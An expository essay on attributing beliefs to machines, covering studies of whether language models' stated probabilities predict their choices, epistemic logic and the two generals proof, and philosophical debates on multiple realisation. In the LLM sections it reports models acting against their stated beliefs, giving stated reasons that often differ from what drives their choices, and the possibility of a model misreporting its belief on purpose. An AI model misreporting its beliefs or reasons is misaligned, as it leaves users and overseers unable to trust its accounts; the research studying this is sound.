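The experiment covered nine models: Google's Gemma 3 in three sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the Chinese models Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model was given 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in three domains, for a total of 216,000 requests. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a model gave readable answers to all 16 prompts. This excluded more than a third of Llama's Werewolf cases but almost none of the two GPT models'.

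For each model and domain, they estimated the quantities in the formula from about 80% of the cases and tested the forecasts on the rest. In one test, they inferred z from a model's three answers about likelihood and predicted its 13 decisions, and in the other they did the reverse.

One measure of the forecasts' accuracy was concordance. Among pairs of cases in which the model gave different answers, this is the share that the forecast put in the right order. Random guessing would order half the pairs correctly. For the most capable models, the forecasts ordered 80% to 95% of pairs correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They were much worse for the least capable models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or letting the curves take more flexible shapes, made almost no difference.

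A harder test was to predict kinds of decision that the forecaster had never seen. For this, Smolin and Wilder put the threshold τ that each prompt implied into the formula, and used the same α and β for all of the prompts:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They could then estimate α and β from, say, thresholds and bets, and use them to predict decisions about error costs. They also left a domain out of the estimates, and finally a domain and a kind of prompt together. For the most capable models, forecasts based on other decisions still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. An observer could learn how such a model acts on its beliefs about kidney patients and survey experiments, then predict what it would do in Werewolf. Forecasts based only on the answers about likelihood did about as well, but explained less of the variation when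 Werewolf was the domain left out.

Forecasts for the weaker models lost much more accuracy in these tests, partly because those models responded to the wording. They often had to be more confident to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent threshold, although Smolin and Wilder pointed out that this could be a reasonable dislike of risk. The strongest models showed almost none of these effects. The weaker models were still more likely to say yes when the inferred belief was higher, so Smolin and Wilder thought it useful to ascribe degrees of belief to them too, without assuming that the models hold these beliefs as probabilities.

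For the best models, the single probability that a model stated had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined, so we hardly need the statistics. If GPT-5.6 Terra states a 15% chance of kidney disease, anyone can work out in their head that it will probably accept the bets at 9 to 1 and 19 to 1 and decline those at 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. This is very close to what McCarthy meant by prediction "without any computer at all".

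#### Beliefs that form during reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and because the process is partly random, the same model can reason differently about the same case. Smolin and Wilder examined the effect on 30 cases from each domain with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning without asking it for a number, then asked for a probability five times after each one, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case.

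In a second experiment, the researchers generated 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and gave the model all 16 prompts after each one. Forecasts were generally better, sometimes much better, when based on other answers that followed the same reasoning, though answers that followed different reasoning about the same case were still of some use. An observer can therefore make a rough forecast from what the model tends to believe, and can improve on it by knowing what the model believes at that point in the conversation.

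#### Is the gain due to the beliefs?

Smolin and Wilder compared their forecasts with chance, with the average answer to each prompt, and with more complicated versions of their own formula, but not with a good forecaster who attributes no beliefs to the model. Such a forecaster might notice that a model screening a patient at a 20% threshold nearly always screens the same patient at 10%, or might predict the decision directly from the patient's age and medical history.

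The best answer to this objection is that the forecasts worked in unfamiliar domains. Rules about age and kidney disease do not help predict decisions in Werewolf, but the relation between confidence and action is the same in both domains. A formula that worked equally well in all three domains would probably have to include a quantity that rose with the evidence and determined the decision. It would be hard to say how this quantity differed from a degree of belief, at least for the purpose of prediction.

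Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared their predictions of models' choices with those of simple rules. They gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four features. They used a model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each feature, then used these weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time across eight versions of four models. Giving every feature equal weight was 11% less accurate, and predicting the option that was better on more features was 17% less accurate. The weights are closer to priorities than to beliefs about facts, but they show that a description of what guides a model's choices can predict those choices better than simple rules applied to the same information.

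### When models act against what they say

Asking a language model is the easiest way to find out what it believes, but its answer helps to predict its behaviour only if it acts accordingly. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models, often didn't act in line with their answers.

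Researchers first asked the models how likely various future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the current market odds, gave it 100 imaginary dollars, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that thinks an event is 80% likely should bet on it if the market puts it at 60%. No model bet on the side that matched its stated belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. Most of the models had handled bets on a fair coin correctly, so they could do the task in a simple case.

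Learning from the market odds doesn't explain why a model would bet against its own estimate, even if such learning is reasonable. If the estimate moved from 80% towards the market's 60%, the model should still bet on the event, though the case for doing so would be weaker. When Pal and colleagues changed how the winnings counted, each model still bet on the same side about 90% of the time. A model's earlier bets would have predicted its new ones much better than its stated beliefs would.

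Two other experiments gave milder results. In one, models answering trivia questions had a perfectly reliable search tool, to use only if they were unsure. They generally used it somewhat more when their confidence was low, but for some models and ways of measuring confidence, the two were almost unrelated. In the other, models were told that their answers were wrong. Most were a little more likely to abandon answers they had been less confident in, and GPT-4o and its smaller version showed this pattern most consistently. Whether a model acted on its confidence had little to do with whether it was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave with 80% confidence, for example, were right about 80% of the time.

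If a model answers even when its confidence is low, we may even predict its behaviour better by assuming it will answer than by attributing beliefs to it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models gave useful estimates of their confidence but kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties and they could have abstained. They would have lost much less by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was low.

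*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) sets out two conditions that a stated belief should meet to explain a model's decisions. The belief should include all the information the model has that affects the decision, and the decisions should shift in a consistent direction as the belief gets stronger. The paper proves that if both conditions hold, the model's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational agent who really holds the stated belief. The proof doesn't require knowing what the agent wants.

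The first condition is easy to check with two groups of patients. Suppose a model gives every patient in both groups a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease only in one group. If that group has the disease more often than the other, the model must have used some information that its stated 30% left out.

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the amount of missing information was usually small. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis by only about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama. The models did better on the second test. In nine combinations, the decisions clearly moved in a consistent direction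 as the stated probability rose, and only one combination clearly violated the condition. Yamin and colleagues acknowledged that even a model that passed both tests might be misreporting its belief on purpose.

Models' stated reasons are a weaker guide to their behaviour. Freedman and Toni asked each model which feature mattered most to its choice. The answer matched the feature that best explained the predicted choice only 61% of the time. In 314 cases where the model named a different feature from the one inferred from its behaviour, Freedman and Toni removed each in turn. Removing the named feature changed the model's choice in 36% of cases, while removing the inferred feature changed it in 59%.

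The bets in Pal and colleagues' experiment seem to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's results, where the best models' stated probabilities predicted their bets very well. The models explain part of the difference, since Smolin and Wilder found that consistency rose with capability, and their strongest models were more than a year newer. The tasks also differed, as Smolin and Wilder offered bets with simple odds and put all the evidence in the prompt, whereas Pal and colleagues asked about real future events and gave a market price that the models might have misunderstood. It would be wise to check a few of a model's decisions in a new kind of task before relying on its stated confidence there.

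### Forecasts for longer conversations

In a longer conversation, a forecaster also has to know how the model's beliefs will change as it learns more. If the model followed Bayes' rule, the usual standard for updating beliefs, anyone who knew its starting beliefs and the evidence could calculate its new ones.

Language models follow Bayes' rule inconsistently. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. With some, the models changed their beliefs in a nearly Bayesian way, while with others they seemed to use learned rules of thumb. These rules of thumb often gave better results on the task than an exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities were inaccurate. Someone who assumed strict Bayesian reasoning would therefore mispredict the model even where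 it was doing well.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the stronger models mostly gave coherent probabilities within one conversation, but probabilities collected from separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 100%. Models updated their beliefs badly when they answered without reasoning first, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the correct answer.

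Long interactions make forecasting harder still. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the way models updated their beliefs in games of incomplete information departed further from Bayes' rule as the rounds went on. In the early rounds, the beliefs measured inside the models followed the rule much better than the beliefs the models stated. Smolin and Wilder forecast only single decisions, even in Werewolf, where the model read a transcript up to one point and then answered. They left to future work how well beliefs predict behaviour in longer tasks.

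### Can people make these forecasts?

In Smolin and Wilder's study, a statistical procedure made the forecasts from thousands of each model's answers. People usually have far fewer answers to judge from. After a model answers a chemistry question correctly, someone may conclude that it knows chemistry and trust it with the next question.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this kind of inference. In an online survey, people estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task.

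For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, but the changes they did make followed a pattern. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that had and one that hadn't, it distinguished them correctly 81% of the time. Its predictions suggested that a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one, and that people who see a model fail an easy question expect it to fail a hard one.

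They then used this small model to stand in for people and compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight language models. The predictions fitted GPT-4 best when trusting a wrong answer was no worse than rejecting a right one, and worst when it was 99 times as bad. In the second case, however, the scores differed very little. GPT-4 scored 0.379, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored highest at 0.392. The result is therefore better evidence that people were too confident in all of these models than that they were especially wrong about GPT-4.

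A better model can do more harm if people misjudge what it can do. In an example from the study, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. People correctly judge that the first model can do only arithmetic, so they give it the 100 arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. They conclude that the second model can do mathematics, so they give it all 300 questions and get wrong answers to the 100 on single-variable calculus.

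Vafa and colleagues found real mistakes of this kind with Llama-2 70B. After seeing it solve a problem in economics, people became more confident that it could do a sum, but it got the sum wrong. The model also kept track of which positions the players in a football team had swapped, then failed on an almost identical question. We would rightly expect a person who solved the first problem in each pair to solve the second. The people in the survey expected the same of the model, and in these cases they were wrong.

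The study had no group that used a plainer description, such as the model's past scores on each kind of question, so it doesn't show whether such a group would have predicted better. People saw only one answer before judging, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested. Vafa and colleagues thought people's judgments might change as they came to understand the models better, and recommended repeating the survey over time.

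## Proving general statements about every run

McCarthy's third reason is that ascribing beliefs to a program may let us derive general statements that we could not get from any finite number of simulations. A bank, for example, wants to be sure that its cash machine will never overdraw an account, whatever its customers do. McCarthy gave no example of such a derivation.

The best example comes from research on computer networks. Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990; first version 1984) defines "knows" exactly and uses the definition to prove that no program can do a certain simple task. Network engineers already talked about what computers know. They would say, for example, that once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that a packet of data has arrived and can discard its copy. But their formal proofs avoided such talk, so the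 intuitive argument ended up "buried in combinatorial proofs". Halpern and Moses wanted to make the intuitive argument part of the proof.

### What a computer in a network knows

In a network of computers that communicate only by sending messages, a run is one complete history of the network, including every message and when it arrives, if it does. A point is a moment in a run. At each point, a computer has a local history, which consists of its starting state and the messages it has sent and received so far, with their times if it has a clock. The set of all possible runs represents the network.

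Computer i knows p at a point if p is true at every point, in any run, where i has the same local history. If h(i, r, t) stands for i's local history at time t in run r, then:

K<sub>i</sub>p is true at (r, t) if and only if p is true at every (r′, t′) for which h(i, r′, t′) = h(i, r, t)

Suppose the network may lose messages but never delivers one that wasn't sent. Just after sending a packet, the sender has the same local history whether or not the packet gets through, so it doesn't know that the packet has arrived, even if it has. Once the sender receives the acknowledgement, its local history is one that occurs only at points where the packet has already arrived, so it knows that the packet has arrived.

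Rosenschein and Kaelbling defined information similarly for their situated automata, but they used a machine's current state, which may not record earlier messages. Halpern and Moses also allowed that definition, but preferred complete histories for proving that something is impossible. A complete history includes everything a computer has observed, so if the computer can't do a task with that knowledge, it can't do it at all.

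They also defined knowledge for groups. p is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end.

A puzzle about muddy children shows why the levels matter. The children can see one another's foreheads but not their own, and only Alice and Bob are muddy. Every child can see at least one muddy forehead, so they all know that somebody is muddy. But for all Alice knows, her own forehead is clean and Bob sees no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows that somebody is muddy. Their father then announces that at least one child is muddy. Each child already knew this, but now each also knows that the others know it. When he asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy, they all say no. Alice realises that Bob would have said yes if her forehead had been clean, and Bob reasons the same way about Alice, so both say yes when he asks again.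 The number of levels of knowledge needed equals the number of muddy children.

### The two generals

In the coordinated attack problem, no number of levels is enough. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. They have no plan at first, and their generals can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too.

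General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so A won't attack yet. B understands this and sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B doesn't know the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. So A would have to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then B would have to acknowledge that. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the generals always need another.

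This story covers only generals who acknowledge each other in turn. Halpern and Moses covered every possible plan with a proof by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack. They assumed that each general acts by fixed rules on what he has observed, and that neither attacks if no message gets through. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that under some plan both generals attack in a run where k + 1 messages arrive, and that A sent the last of these.
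2. Consider another run that is the same up to the last message, but in which that message and all later ones get lost. A has the same local history in both runs, so A attacks in this run too.
3. The plan must guarantee that nobody attacks alone, so B also attacks in this run. The plan therefore needed only k messages.
4. Repeating these steps removes one message after another, until both generals attack although no message has arrived. This contradicts the assumption that they wouldn't.

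The table applies this to a plan that calls for an attack after three messages.

| Run | Messages that arrive | Who can't tell this run from the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's proposal, B's acknowledgement, A's reply | A, who doesn't find out whether the reply arrived |
| 2 | A's proposal, B's acknowledgement | B, who doesn't find out whether the acknowledgement arrived |
| 3 | A's proposal | A, who doesn't find out whether the proposal arrived |
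| 4 | None | |

If the generals attack in run 1, A must attack in run 2, so B must too. B must then attack in run 3, and the same reasoning extends to run 4.

The proof covers every way messengers could get lost in infinitely many plans, including plans that use a million messengers or send ten copies of everything. Simulations could only show particular plans failing in particular runs. The result goes further than McCarthy's third reason, which concerned a single program, because it covers every program anyone could write for the task.

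### The proof in terms of common knowledge

The numbered steps above don't use the word "knows". Halpern and Moses also gave a proof that does, which combines two results.

Under any plan that works, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. If A attacks, A also attacks at every point that looks the same to A, and B must attack at all those points too. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same argument so does B. This holds whenever they attack, in any run, so each also knows that the other knows it, and so on through every level.

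The other result is that sending messages that may get lost can't make anything common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge at a point only if it is true at every point we can reach through a chain in which each point looks the same as the next to someone in the group. As in the table, such a chain connects every run to one in which no messages arrive. So a fact can be common knowledge only if it would have been common knowledge without any messages. The generals don't attack without messages, so it never becomes common knowledge that they are attacking, and they never attack.

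The result about messages isn't specific to attacks, so it applies to any fact and any group of two or more computers. It also applies to networks where every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on how long it takes. A variant of the argument shows that the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will attack later.

Common knowledge is still possible when it doesn't depend on messages. If everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five. The generals can also settle for a high probability of attacking together. If each messenger independently has a one in ten chance of getting lost, A can send six and attack regardless, with one chance in a million that B hears nothing.

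### What the word "knows" contributed

Yemini and Cohen had proved the generals' result in 1979 without reasoning explicitly about knowledge. They showed that if both generals attack in one scenario, only one of them attacks in another. They remarked that such arguments ought to be shorter and would be more convincing with proper tools. Halpern and Moses thought knowledge was the right tool, because saying that a general doesn't know something means that it is false in another possible scenario that looks the same to him. "Know" is therefore shorthand for the comparison that Yemini and Cohen had made. Chandy and Misra, two computer scientists at the University of Texas, acknowledged that saying processes "learn" about one another was anthropomorphic, and similarly built their theory on a formal relation between computations.

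Programmers also have a way to prove statements about every run without comparing scenarios. They look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Suppose a cash machine keeps a balance b for an account:

1. At the start, b is 40, so b is not negative.
2. The only step that lowers b is "if the request x is at most b, pay out x and subtract x from b", which leaves at least 0.
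3. Therefore b is never negative in any run.

These three lines cover every possible sequence of customer requests. In *win and sin*, Lamport extended this kind of reasoning to programs with several parts running at once, and presented it as a more rigorous replacement for arguments about behaviour.

In his third reason, McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs only with simulation, but one can also reason from the program's listing, as Dijkstra recommended. A computer can check every state of a small enough program. The delivery cart's memory has only 120 states, so if its surroundings are equally simple, a finite check can cover infinitely many runs.

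Some statements about knowledge only restate invariants. Suppose two cash machines share an account and pass an electronic token back and forth, and a machine may pay out money only while it holds the token. One invariant is that there is exactly one token. So a machine holding the token knows that the other machine doesn't have it, but saying so adds no information about the runs.

Statements about ignorance, by contrast, depend on more than one run. To show that A doesn't know whether the last message arrived, we need two runs that look the same to A, one in which the message arrived and one in which it didn't. We could describe these runs without using the word "know", but for "A doesn't know that B knows that A knows" we would have to describe a chain of them, and the vocabulary of knowledge saves us that work.

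Engineers sometimes want to prove what an observer can find out. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, used knowledge to state two such requirements. A system is diagnosable if, whenever a fault occurs, an observer eventually knows that it has occurred, and opaque if the observer never knows that a secret event has occurred. Suppose a machine normally shows a green light and may develop a fault that nobody can see directly. The observer always finds out about the fault if the light always turns red two steps later, and never does if the light stays green. If the light always turns red eventually but may take any length of time, the machine is still diagnosable, though nobody can promise a diagnosis by a particular time. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) uses a similar logic to state requirements for explainability, defining what an agent knows by comparing histories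 that look the same to it.

Checking such statements automatically can take an enormous amount of computation, especially when they concern what one agent knows about another's knowledge. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) therefore studies a restricted logic for systems in which timing matters. A formula in this logic can express that A knows that A knows something, but not that A knows that B knows it, which excludes the kind of statement that explains why the generals fail.

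The case of the generals partly supports Dijkstra's warning, in *On anthropomorphism in science*, against following a program step by step. Following the acknowledgements one by one shows only that one way of exchanging messages never ends, while the general proof requires comparing complete runs. But his worry about uncontrolled human associations applies to informal talk of what programs know, not to a defined term used in the kind of proof he wanted. The definition controls those associations, so nothing in the proof depends on what it is like to be unsure.

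### Finding faster protocols

Reasoning about knowledge has also improved protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. In the Byzantine agreement problem, a group of computers, some of which may be faulty, must agree on one value. Moses (1986), in *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, reported improved protocols for this problem and many related ones.

Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) automated some of this work in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*. They used MCK, a model checker, or program that checks whether a formula is true in every run of a system. One protocol they examined, FloodSet, comes from a textbook. In each round, every computer sends all the others the set of values it has seen. In the textbook version, if up to t computers may crash, each computer waits t + 1 rounds and then chooses the lowest value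 it has seen.

The researchers wanted to know how early all the working computers could decide in the same round. In their analysis, a computer can decide on a value as soon as it believes there is common belief, among the computers that aren't faulty, that some computer started with that value. Here, a computer believes a statement if it knows that the statement is true unless the computer itself is faulty. A faulty computer can therefore have a false belief. For instance, if its outgoing messages get lost and it doesn't detect the loss, it may believe that the others have received its value.

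The researchers used the belief formula to specify what MCK should search for, and MCK found that with three computers, of which two may crash, the group can sometimes decide after two rounds instead of three. We can see why without mentioning belief. If at least two computers are still working after two rounds, at most one has crashed, so there was a round without a crash, and the working computers have all seen the same values. If only one is still working, there is no other working computer to disagree with it. In general, n computers never need more than n − 1 rounds, even if more than n − 2 of them may crash.

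MCK could handle only small groups, but its checks suggested a pattern. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) then used a proof about knowledge to establish the pattern for groups of any size, much as McCarthy had hoped. The paper also used knowledge to analyse a new protocol, SendWaste, which finishes at most one round later than the fastest possible protocol but sends smaller messages.

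### Knowing too much

Under this definition a computer, like Newell's agent, knows everything that follows from what it knows, a property that philosophers call logical omniscience. For example, a computer that receives the product of two secret prime numbers immediately knows both primes, even if calculating them would take it centuries, because they are the same in every run where it receives that number. It also knows every fact that is true throughout all runs, even if its own memory never changes. Halpern and Moses acknowledged that knowledge in this sense requires neither awareness nor computation.

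Assuming omniscience does no harm in a proof of impossibility, because if generals who draw every possible conclusion can't coordinate an attack, real generals can't either. The assumption matters more when we want a program to succeed. A designer may write "decide as soon as you know that it is safe", but must then replace "know" with a test that the computer can carry out. Alpturer and colleagues pointed out that when computers may fail both to send and to receive messages, reaching agreement as fast as possible requires NP-hard calculations, which are at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution.

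What a computer knows also depends on which runs are possible, so ruling out some runs can change what the program does in the others. *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* illustrates this effect, which a researcher named Sanders had pointed out, with the instruction "if you know that x = 0, then add 1 to y". Suppose that y starts at 0, x never changes, and the computer can't observe x. If x may be either 0 or 1, the computer never knows that x is 0, so y is always 0. But if we rule out the runs in which x is 1, the computer does know that x is 0, and y rises. The statement "y is always 0" was true of every run but became false when we ruled some out, which can't happen with an ordinary program.

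### When beliefs can be false

McCarthy's third reason is about beliefs, which may be false, but the proof about the generals is about knowledge, which is always true. Halpern and Moses also considered beliefs that depend only on a computer's local history and don't have to be true.

In their example, R2 sends D2 a message that arrives either at once or after, say, exactly one second. D2 doesn't know when R2 sent it. After one second, R2 knows that D2 has the message. But D2 may have received it only then, so D2 must wait another second to be sure that R2 knows D2 has it. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes more time, so the message never becomes common knowledge. Suppose instead that R2 believes the message is common knowledge as soon as R2 has sent it, and D2 believes this on receiving it. R2 is then wrong for at most a second, though this may still be long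 enough to do damage, as when some sites of a database have recorded a transaction and others haven't.

According to Halpern and Moses, the computers will never discover that such beliefs are false if every local history that can occur also occurs in some run where all the beliefs are true. This is much weaker than a guarantee that the beliefs are true, because an error the computers never detect may still harm someone else.

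By the original definition, even people can't gain common knowledge of anything new, since no two people hear a sentence at exactly the same instant. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) avoided this by tying each person's knowledge to an event instead of a moment. A woman sending a letter knows that when the recipient gets it, he will know that she knew its contents when she sent it, and so on. Under their definition, a letter sent by carrier pigeon can create common knowledge even if it takes seven or eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive. This doesn't help the two generals, whose messengers may never arrive.

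If a program's beliefs can be false, proving a general statement about what it believes does not by itself prove one about the world. Neither of the two cash machines that paid out the same 40 dollars ever paid out money it believed was not in the account, yet the account was overdrawn. To rule out overdrafts, we also need to know how the machines' beliefs can be wrong.

If a single machine handles all withdrawals and records only cash deposits late, its recorded balance may be too low but never too high. It may falsely believe that a customer has too little money and refuse her withdrawal until the next day, but she can't overdraw her account. The belief explains the refusal, while the guarantee against overdrafts depends on the invariant that the recorded balance never exceeds the real one.

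Programs that deal with false beliefs also have to withdraw conclusions when those conclusions lose their support. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for conversations with language models. The system records each claim made so far, what it depends on and whether it still holds. In one scenario, a team chooses software based on several assumptions. When one assumption changes, the system flags the choice for review but leaves an unrelated decision about access alone.

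He and colleagues proved that for any such map, withdrawing a claim identifies exactly the claims with a recorded chain of support leading back to it. They also tested the system on long lists of facts, over a third of which were replaced by later ones. With its help, five language models answered simple questions about the current facts with 94% to 98% accuracy, compared with 46% to 95% without it. The researchers chose to check the conversation because proving things about the network that produces the text is much harder. However, in ordinary conversations a language model has to build the map from what people write, and the theorem can't guarantee that the model has recorded the claims correctly.

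## Generalising across different implementations

A proof about every run of a network concerns machines that follow known rules, but engineers also want statements that cover machines built in different ways to do the same job. McCarthy did not include this kind of generality in his six reasons, but it fits his preference for belief predicates that apply to a whole family of machines. He also remarked that, across all possible thermostats, the beliefs we ascribe have "greater constancy" than the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature.

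### One set of beliefs, three mechanisms

A thermostat can be implemented in at least three ways. The first uses a strip of two metals joined together. One metal shrinks more than the other as the room cools, so the strip bends until it touches a contact and completes the circuit to the furnace. In the second, a coil of the same kind of strip tips a glass bulb until a drop of mercury rolls to one end and connects two wires. In the third, a chip reads an electronic sensor and compares the reading with a stored number.

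McCarthy's three beliefs, that the room is too cold, OK or too hot, fit all of these devices. The mechanisms behind the first belief differ, and so do the ways they go wrong:

| | Metal strip | Mercury switch | Digital sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes "The room is too cold" when | the strip has bent as far as the contact | the coil has tipped the bulb towards the wires | the reading is at least a degree below the setting |
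| It may believe this falsely when | someone has knocked the strip out of shape | someone has hung the thermostat crooked | corrosion makes the sensor read low |
| It may fail to act on the belief when | dirt covers the contact | a wire has come loose from the bulb | the switch that the chip controls has burnt out |

"It thinks the room is too cold" describes all three faults in the second row equally well, so nobody can use it to decide whether to straighten the thermostat or replace the sensor. In the third row the belief is correct but the furnace stays off. McCarthy considered a similar case where somebody has cut the wires to the furnace. He still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help the person repairing it. He thought this was justified because we can describe the device as a broken temperature control system, and not only as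 a collection of parts.

Ignoring these details lets us predict the behaviour of machines we have never opened. Suppose one thermostat controls a heater and is set to 22 degrees, while another in the same room controls a cooler and is set to 18. Each allows a degree either way. At 20 degrees, the first believes that the room is too cold and the second believes that it is too hot, so the heater and the cooler both run and work against each other. If each thermostat can use any of three mechanisms, there are nine possible pairs, and this explanation covers all of them, as well as any pair that uses a mechanism not yet invented.

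### Fodor's argument from money

Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that physically different states can all be, or "realise", the same mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam introduced the idea into the philosophy of mind, and in 1967 he used it against the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were one physical and chemical state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in that state whenever they were in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. Putnam thought it very unlikely that any state met both conditions.

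Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to laws. His example was Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good, because people hoard the coins that are worth more as metal and spend the others. Every payment is a physical event, but some people pay with strings of shell beads, some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque, so a physical description of all payments would be a long list of things with nothing physical in common. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if this list matched a category that physics needed for its own laws. An economist limited to the categories of physics could therefore not state Gresham's law.

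The encyclopedia retells an example about beliefs from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. We can be almost certain he will dial another 1, because he believes someone is hurt and knows the emergency number is 911. An account of his nerves and muscles would connect one way of learning the number with one way of seeing a crash and one way of moving a finger, but it would leave out what he has in common with other people who make that call.

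Fodor's account also explains why such laws have exceptions. Take the law that a thermostat turns the heat on if it believes the room is too cold. Each mechanism in the table obeys this law for its own physical reason. If dirt covers the metal strip's contact, the thermostat has the belief but the heat stays off. This is an exception to the law about thermostats but not to any law of physics. We could avoid exceptions by writing a separate law for every physical arrangement, but then we would have no general law about thermostats.

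Someone might object that we can join the physical laws together, but Fodor denied that the result would be a law. He agreed it would be true that if the strip touches the contact, or the mercury reaches the wires, or the chip's reading is low enough, then current flows in one of three circuits. Similarly, it is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat, but he saw no third law that "sunlight on plants or friction" produces "carbohydrates or heat".

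Fodor and McCarthy drew different conclusions from this kind of generality. McCarthy thought we need belief talk because our own knowledge is limited. Fodor held that we would need psychology even if brains were on the outside, where we could look at them, because its categories reflect "the way the world is put together". Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, distinguishes two positions that people often confuse. In the weaker one, which is enough for McCarthy's argument, physics settles all the laws, and the other sciences describe the parts of the resulting order that stand out to us and that we can study in our own terms. In the stronger one, which Loewer attributes to Fodor and finds "immensely implausible", the other sciences have laws of their own in addition to those of physics.

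### Kim's objection

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1992) accepted that physically different states might realise the same mental state, but argued that this counts against general laws about the mind. His example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade and all were green, but every piece was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so our sample would not support the general claim that jade is green.

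A property is projectible if finding it together with another property in some cases gives us reason to expect the two together in the next case. Kim argued that a category made up of very different things is not projectible. If it were, evidence would be too easy to get. Suppose many things of kind F are G. They are also examples of "things that are F or H are G", whatever H is. If they confirmed that statement, they would also confirm that things of kind H are G, even if nobody had examined an H.

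Thermostats can mislead us in this way. A metal-strip thermostat keeps a good temperature even when it hangs crooked, but one with a mercury switch has to be level to switch at the right temperature. Someone who had tested a thousand thermostats, all with metal strips, might wrongly conclude that every thermostat works at any angle.

Kim then applied the argument to psychology. Suppose we have strong evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If this is true because of how human brains are wired, we have no reason to expect it of Martians, whose brains are wired differently. Kim added that a particular pain can cause only what its physical state causes. Pains with different physical causes and effects therefore belong to different scientific kinds, and the general science of pain splits into separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians. He called the physical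 explanation of each theory a local reduction. He thought this left psychology without a single subject matter, but did not make it a false science like astrology.

### Fodor's reply

Fodor (1997) replied to Kim in *Special sciences*, a sequel to the earlier paper. Block (1996) reports in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* that part of the reply was that jade and pain are different sorts of category. The list of things that could be jade is closed, because only the minerals that are actually jade could ever be jade, while the list of states that could realise pain is open, since a creature made of silicon might feel pain even if no such creature exists.

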